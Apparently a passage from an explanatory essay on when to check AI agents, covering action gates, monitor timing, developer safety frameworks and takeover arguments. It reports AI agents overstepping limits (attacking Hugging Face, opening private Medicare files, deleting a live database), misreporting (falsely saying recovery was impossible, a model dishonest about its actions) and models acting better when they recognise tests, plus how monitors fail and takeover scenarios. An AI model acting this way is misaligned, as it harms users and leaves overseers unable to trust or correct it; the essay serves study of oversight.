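AMV-Guard spent 38% less on checks than a policy of always verifying, completed almost as many tasks and did far less harm. Always verifying still let many harmful actions through, probably because the checks are sometimes wrong and some facts can't be checked. AMV-Guard can decline an action when doubt remains, so the agent acted in fewer than half the cases. It still allowed every first action that was safe, which suggests it mostly declined the actions it should have.

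The gate worked well only when it could look two checks ahead. When Wang and colleagues switched this feature off during development, the gate allowed only 17% of the safe actions instead of all of them. A single check rarely seemed worth running, so the gate ran hardly any and declined nearly every action. The gate also ran checks more often when the possible loss was larger. In another experiment, they varied only the size of that loss and kept the action and the stored facts the same. The gate ran checks in none of the low-stakes cases, 16% of the medium ones and 63% of the high ones.

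The 0% figure counts only the first action the agent proposed in each case, and it leaves out 40 of the 640 cases because the agent chose the wrong action or misunderstood the task. Counting every harmful action gives 7.0%, or about 135 of the 1,920 runs. The excluded cases account for at most 120 of these, so at least 15 harmful runs were among the cases that the 0% figure covers. The harm in those runs presumably came after the gate had sent the agent back to make a new plan. The simulator also scores only certain kinds of harm, which don't include damage to somebody's reputation, for instance.

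The result did not carry over to other settings. In a second environment, AppWorld, with a simplified version of the gate, 7.9% of first actions were harmful and went ahead, compared with 19.0% for always proceeding and 6.3% for always verifying. Always verifying cost more than twice as much, however, and completed only 11% of the tasks, compared with 28% for the gate and 35.5% for always proceeding. In separate tests with unfamiliar tools, unfamiliar subject matter or loosely worded requests, this share of harmful first actions was between 8% and 15%. The gate can check only the facts it has identified as relevant, so it leaves any others unchecked, however dangerous the action is.

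Also, two-thirds of the actions proposed in the tests would have done harm, which is probably a much higher share than in ordinary use. With fewer outdated facts, a gate like this would have less harm to prevent.

### Why monitors interrupt at the wrong moment

Few studies examine how agents behave over time. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, classified 262 papers on validating agents and found that only 14 focused mainly on whether an agent's behaviour stays acceptable as its task, memory and surroundings change. But several recent studies help explain why monitors tend to interrupt too early, too often or not at all.

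Agents correct many of their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made while using websites and office programs, such as typing the departure airport into the browser's address bar. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps, although in one set of web tasks they recovered from only a third. A monitor that interrupted at every error would therefore do so unnecessarily about half the time. Waiting does little harm when an agent has typed into the wrong box and can clear it, but it's a poor policy when an agent is about to email the wrong person, because the agent can't take the email back once it notices the mistake.

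An interruption can also spoil a run that was going well. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found that interventions consistently made results worse for agents that usually succeeded. For agents that often failed, even the best gains were only about one to three percentage points. Let f be the share of runs that would fail, r the share of those that an interruption rescues, and d the share of good runs that it ruins. A monitor that interrupts every run changes the success rate by

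f × r − (1 − f) × d.

With hypothetical values of 30% for r and 10% for d, an agent that fails half the time gains 10 percentage points, while one that fails one time in ten loses 6. A monitor that predicts failure accurately will interrupt fewer good runs, but it achieves little if the agent responds badly to correction. The paper recommends measuring r and d in a small pilot before using such a monitor, and avoiding interruptions in the first few steps.

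Language models acting as overseers seem inclined to step in early. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), people and language models watched a student work on brain teasers and could intervene with a message. The models intervened 94% of the time, on average about a quarter of the way through, while people intervened 74% of the time, about three-quarters of the way through. With fuller context, the models intervened later and more selectively.

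It is hard to say which check is better timed, because people disagree about when to interrupt an agent. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), an earlier paper by Modgil, three trained annotators marked where they would interrupt an agent during a debugging run of 56 actions. Their agreement was 0.047, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is only one run, but it suggests that a monitor trained on one annotator's choices would mostly learn that person's habits. The timing is clearer for an irreversible action, since any effective check has to come before it.

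Some monitors fail because their designers measured time in seconds. Modgil studied monitors that keep a score that rises with each error and fades over time. In his simplest version, each error adds 0.15, the score halves every 150 seconds, and the alarm is on whenever the score is at least 0.7. If the agent acts once a second, five errors in a row set off the alarm. If the agent acts once a minute, the score fades by 24% between actions, so even an endless series of errors can't push it above 0.62.

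Modgil replayed 20 recorded debugging runs with different intervals between actions. The monitor's alarm came on and almost always stayed on at the shortest intervals, but never came on at intervals of a minute or more. The same monitor could therefore give a permanent alarm for an agent working alone and none for an agent that waits for human approval before each action. A score that fades by a fixed amount with each action, rather than over time, gave identical alarms at every speed. Twenty runs is a small sample, but the arithmetic applies to any monitor whose score fades over time.

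Designers can also set an explicit limit on false alarms from the start, as *Learn then Bet* (2026) does with a monitor that learns when to stop a run. With a small coding agent, the monitor's false alarm rate was 13.64%. It reduced the text the agent had to process by about a third, and the share of the agent's finished answers that were correct rose from 18.3% to 21.6%. The main benefit was avoiding wasted work on runs that would have failed, which is useful even when no harm is at stake.

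### Records read too late, and a deletion that could be reversed

Overseers often record an agent's actions instead of checking each one. The record may be complete within a second, but the detection delay lasts until somebody reads the record and understands what happened.

From July 11 to 13, 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company traced the attack to its own agents on July 20, nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined messages the agents had exchanged in July and published its findings on August 26. To stop the attack while it was under way, OpenAI would have had to discover it and respond within three days.

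The delay was longer in Australia. On June 18, 2026, an agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, six to eleven weeks later, and told the Australian government on September 10, twelve weeks after the incident. OpenAI knew for at least ten days before telling the government, so reading the records sooner would have removed only part of the delay. Only a check before the agent opened the files could have kept them private. A later discovery could still help the government find out what the agent had seen and warn anyone affected, but the government could not begin until OpenAI told it. The next section covers changes OpenAI made to some of its training and release plans after the summer's incidents.

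In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database, and no check stopped the command. The deletion turned out to be reversible, because an earlier version of the data still existed and the customer got his database back. By his account, the agent had first told him that recovery was impossible.

Whether a deletion can be undone depends on the backups as well as the command. Before the agent starts work, the overseer should find out which backups exist, without relying on the agent's word. Copying the data before each destructive command makes it possible to restore the data for as long as the copy survives, and nobody has to predict which commands will be mistakes. An hourly backup limits the loss to about an hour's work, provided the agent can't delete the backup too. Backups can't recall a sent email or undo the disclosure of a private file, so the overseer should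 focus on checking actions like these before they happen.

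## Testing an AI model before further training, internal use and release

A company developing an AI model has to decide whether to train it further, let staff use it, or release it to the public. Each step gives the model new opportunities to act. Here the model is the agent, the company is the overseer, and the constraints are the company's rules for the model, such as staying within its assigned task and reporting honestly what it has done.

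A developer can wait for test results before making each decision, so it is in a better position than the driver in the desert. People disagree about how well a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour once it has more freedom and power.

### What each commitment makes hard to undo

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. The table separates four commitments a developer can make.

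| Commitment | What the developer can reverse | What it cannot reverse | Tests that can come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A further training run | It can delete the new version and return to a saved one | The money spent, and anything the model did to outside systems | Tests of saved versions, smaller runs, attempts to escape from the training environment |
| Use inside the company | It can withdraw access | Actions the model took with employees' permissions | Simulated office tasks, records from training |
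| Public release | It can switch off the service | What users have already done or learned with the model | Records of internal use, tests by outsiders |
| Publication of the weights | Almost nothing once others have copies | Other people's use of the model, including versions they have changed | All of these, and tests of copies retrained to remove the safeguards |

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats publishing the weights and selling access through a controlled interface as two types of deployment. The difference matters a lot for the timing of checks, because a developer who finds a fault a week after release can still act on it if the model is behind a controlled interface.

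Developers' rules used to concentrate on release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability, meaning one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Only the more dangerous "Critical" level also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* assesses severe risks from models in public use, but it assesses those from internal models only in some cases, where the model might get around oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, so a check just before release would have come too late.

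OpenAI has since changed its approach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. During research, the company knows least about how the model will behave, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it trains its most advanced models without live internet access. As access widens, the company relies more on the model's own conduct.

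Each stage can also serve as a test for the next one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some of its staff use a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. It then replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and that everything they missed was low severity. This evidence is useful but limited, because the company had designed the safeguards with those failures in mind. Only further use could show whether they catch new kinds of failure.

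### A shelved release and a condition on further training

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In internal tests, the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, in two ways: it was more often dishonest about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

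Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which Jain said is particularly high for models that reach users. The test results therefore changed the decision on public release, but apparently no other decision. OpenAI still hoped to train the same base model further and build later versions of GPT-6 from it. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models the week before, but GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't one of them.

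OpenAI's second announcement that day, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, proposed that developers of the most advanced models should have to document their safety argument before continuing any reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earns a high score. Ideally the document would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a definition that also covers training. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

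Under the proposed guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks, contain it in environments that they repeatedly try to break, and monitor it live with the power to pause a run automatically. The guidelines also call for records of the model's actions that nobody can alter later, which would have helped at Hung Hom. The guidelines do not cover internal use or release.

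A safety case for training must cover a model that is still changing. Tests on Monday show how the model behaves that day, but training may have changed its behavior by Friday. The developer therefore needs evidence that the model was safe at the start and that any problems will be detected during the run.

OpenAI had tried something similar in August. After the Hugging Face attack and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level in hacking, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it also held back its largest planned run while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence about the model's behaviour. It started the large run on August 28, according to its later account, *Path to Astra*.

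Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff should then pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both steps take the full time, the model can continue for an hour. That would have been soon enough to interrupt a three-day attack, but far too late to stop an agent from sending an email.

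### When a model recognises a test

If a model behaves better when it infers that somebody is testing it, its results will make it look safer than it is. Unlike hospital staff, who know when an inspector is in the building, a model has to rely on clues. Tests often contain them, such as a password left conveniently in an open file.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a joint study of this problem, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They tested versions of a model from different points in an experimental run of reinforcement learning for covert misconduct, such as hiding a mistake from the user. They measured how often the model wrote in its reasoning that the task might be a test of its conduct. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over the run.

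Researchers trained a model called o3 to avoid covert actions, and the rate of such actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. To find out whether recognising the tests had contributed to this fall, they altered the model's reasoning. Covert actions became less common when the reasoning mentioned a test and more common when it didn't. Part of the fall may therefore reflect the model's better ability to spot tests.

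A recognition rate of 20.6% would distort the results only slightly if the model recognised tests at random. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of all tests, but never in those it recognises. It then breaks the rule in about 1.3% (1 / 0.794) of the tests it doesn't recognise. If it recognises 95% of tests, that figure rises to 20%. Even a low recognition rate can mislead, however, if the model mostly recognises the tests of its most dangerous behaviour, or recognises tests without writing that it has done so.

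By 2026, models recognized tests often enough to prevent an assessment. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report published with the model in February, describes how Apollo tested early versions. Apollo saw no egregious misconduct, but the model often said that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would take a long time, so it gave no formal assessment. Apollo's tests finished before Anthropic decided to release the model, but the further experiments would have finished after that decision.

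Researchers have tried several ways to correct for models recognising tests. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic located patterns of activity that occur inside the model when it recognises a test, and suppressed them during some tests. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often. This suggests that ordinary tests had made the model look better behaved than it was, although suppressing the patterns may also have affected other parts of its thinking. Replaying real sessions, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, may also help, because real work contains fewer of the clues that reveal a test.

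OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking how often a model recognizes tests during training and setting levels at which a run must stop. A developer could stay under such a limit by accident if training taught the model to stop mentioning tests while still noticing them. The guidelines reduce this risk by hiding the model's reasoning from the automatic graders, so that training does not directly reward the model for leaving anything out of its reasoning.

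Outside assessors are now examining the same question. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026. Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess four claims about OpenAI's models:

- training did not reward them for subverting the company's intentions;
- strong tests do not bring out subversion;
- they have not attempted it during internal use;
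- the company could detect the reasoning behind it.

The last claim is especially important because a pass is more convincing when testers could have seen the model deciding to hide something. Mowshowitz welcomed the arrangement but argued that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September.

### Evidence from before a model could overpower people

Even if a model behaved well in every test and believed that each test was a real situation, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would still doubt that it was safe to make the model much more powerful. Their argument, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement, concerns the difference between a model that cannot overpower humanity and one that can.

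Developers can safely test only a model that has no realistic way to take control, since a serious failure by a model that could take control would leave nobody to learn from it. The weaker model may cooperate because rebellion would fail, while the stronger one would have to keep behaving well even though rebellion could succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a colleague the pretend dictator of a town to find out whether he would be a safe dictator of a country. The townspeople can still throw him out, so the test never tempts him with power that nobody can take away.

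Researchers could simulate the opportunity, or study the model's internal workings and predict what it would do. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that both methods depend on a theory of how the model's mind will change as it grows more capable and possibly designs its own successors. They argue that nobody can test this theory under real conditions until it is too late to correct it. They accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt, as with some space probes, but say this requires a thorough understanding that AI researchers lack.

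Gradualists reply that developers will not jump from one kind of model to the other. Models that now handle short tasks will take on work that lasts days and then months, and will manage other models, with real consequences at each step. For disaster to come without warning, every model along the way would have to conceal its aims perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Gradualists expect increasingly large failures first, with developers learning something from each. They accept that developers might explain the failures away, but that would mean wasting many chances rather than having only one.

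This reply argues persuasively that warnings will come, but less persuasively that developers will learn enough from them. A company that relies too heavily on a faulty model to stop using it may find a patch that makes the fault rarer without removing its cause. The next model then has fewer visible faults, and those that remain are harder to find. Correcting a hundred failures also doesn't show that the same methods will work on a model with an option that no earlier model had.

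Evidence could favour either side before anyone builds such a model. The gradualist case would be stronger if researchers correctly predicted how each new model would behave with wider access, including kinds of failure they had not trained against. It would also be stronger if models almost entirely stopped lying or exceeding their instructions in work they can otherwise do. Yudkowsky and Soares's case would be stronger if a model's behaviour changed abruptly when it gained a new opportunity, or if faults disappeared from tests but kept appearing in use.

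The events of 2026 provide some evidence for both views. The failures were visible and varied in severity, and they led OpenAI to delay training and shelve a release, much as gradualists expect. But internal use revealed faults that earlier tests had missed, and GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on honesty despite the lessons of the summer. None of these models could have overpowered humanity, so people still disagree about how much we can learn from their behaviour about a model that could.

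### A point of no return that nobody notices

Both sides of this argument focus on the moment when a model becomes able to take control. The time for preventing a disaster may run out sooner. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that people trying to reduce the risk could pass their point of no return years before an AI has any visible political power. He gives three ways it might happen:

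- A developer has a superhuman system safely confined, but nobody knows how to make it trustworthy. Other developers will soon have their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger.
- Weaker systems have spread through the economy. They earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow development or keep them out of positions of power.
- AI tools for persuasion have made public debate so tribal that governments and AI projects no longer take the risk seriously.

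In the first case, testing the confined system would not help even if it behaved perfectly in every test, because the danger comes from a system that another company has yet to build. In the other two, the overseer may have good evidence but be unable to act on it. In the terms used for the exporter's ship, the response time has become so long that the last useful moment has already passed.

Suppose another developer will release a dangerous system in 24 months, a convincing set of tests takes 6 months, and governments would need 20 months to agree on a restriction and enforce it. The tests should then have begun 2 months ago. If governments had prepared the agreement in advance and could bring it into force in 4 months, testing could begin as late as 14 months from now.

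Kokotajlo acknowledges that influence may be lost gradually, and that the loss may already have begun. That makes his claim hard to test, since nobody could easily tell whether a particular year was the last useful one. The claim is most helpful when tied to a particular response, such as an agreement between companies, because people can at least estimate its delays.

### Bostrom's case for a late, short pause

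A developer that has decided to pause must still choose when. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom models this choice for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. He considers only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that without superintelligence they have 40 years left on average, or a death rate of 2.5% a year. A successful launch cures ageing and gives them about 1,400 years, while a failed launch kills everyone at once.

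If the only choice is between launching now and never, and x is the chance of failure, launching gives people a longer expected life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. Waiting can be better than either, because safety research reduces the risk in the meantime, though people continue to die of other causes. Let m₀ be the death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and r the rate at which the risk of failure declines. Bostrom's solution amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to

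(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The table applies this formula to several starting risks.

| Fall in risk per year | Risk at which to launch | Wait from 5% risk | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The wait is longest when research progresses at a moderate rate. If research makes hardly any progress, waiting adds too little safety to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes small enough that a long wait is unnecessary. Valuing future years less than present ones lengthens the wait in this model, while assuming that life after the launch will be much better generally shortens it.

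So far Bostrom has treated the rate of progress as constant. He then divides the time into a phase before anyone has a system capable enough to launch and a phase after. In the first, researchers can study only the system's weaker predecessors. In the second, they can probe the system itself and use it to help with the research, so he assumes very fast progress for some weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about a year, and much slower progress after that. This assumption is the main reason the model favours a late pause.

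In an example with invented numbers, a finished system has a 20% risk of catastrophe. Research halves that risk in three months, cuts the remaining risk by 30% over the next year, and cuts it by only 5% a year after that.

| Launch | Risk at launch | Chance of surviving both the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 20% | 80.0% |
| After 3 months | 10% | 89.4% |
| After 15 months | 7% | 90.1% |
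| After 27 months | 6.7% | 88.2% |

The best of these pauses lasts 15 months. If developers instead waited those 15 months before they had the system, with the risk falling by 5% a year, and then launched it at once, the chance of survival would be 78.7%, which is lower than with no pause. In some of Bostrom's settings, speeding up the first phase is even worthwhile, because developers then reach the period of fast progress sooner.

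He also adds tests to the model. The decision-maker doesn't know the initial risk, and considers seven values between 1% and 99% equally likely. Each time research has cut the risk by a fifth, she runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and continue working if it fails, instead of launching on a fixed date. By the first test, her average estimate of the risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. It drops to 24% if the system passes and rises to 64% if it fails.

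These tests assume that the system never recognises them. Suppose it recognises the test and passes in half the cases where it would otherwise have failed. A pass then lowers the estimate only to 34%, while a fail still raises it to 64%. Recognition therefore makes a pass weaker evidence for launching, but a fail is still equally strong evidence against it, which is one reason to take GPT-6.1 Astra's poor results seriously.

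One objection to Bostrom's model is that it ignores future generations, as he points out. His earlier work showed that even very long delays can be best if we count future generations and the delay reduces the risk of extinction. Another objection is that the result depends on assuming a successful launch would give people 1,400 years of life. If it gave them 60 years instead, the best wait at a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year would rise from eight months to almost eleven years.

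Yudkowsky and Soares would question the burst of safety progress. If tests on a confined system are poor evidence of what it will do once it can overpower people, researchers might fix many visible faults during the pause without reducing the risk much. The model also rests on the assumption that the system does no harm before launch. In practice, it could escape during testing or somebody could steal its weights. In Kokotajlo's first example, it is already too late once a confined system exists.

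Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. A government ban could drive the work into secret military programs, or become permanent. He therefore says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

He thinks the least risky kind of pause is one that a leading developer takes alone and that ends when a competitor catches up. He estimates that any current lead is only a few months, while the best pause in his model often lasts months or a few years. In the invented example, a developer with a three-month lead would still get most of the benefit, because the chance of survival rises from 80.0% to 89.4% in those three months and by less than one percentage point over the following year.
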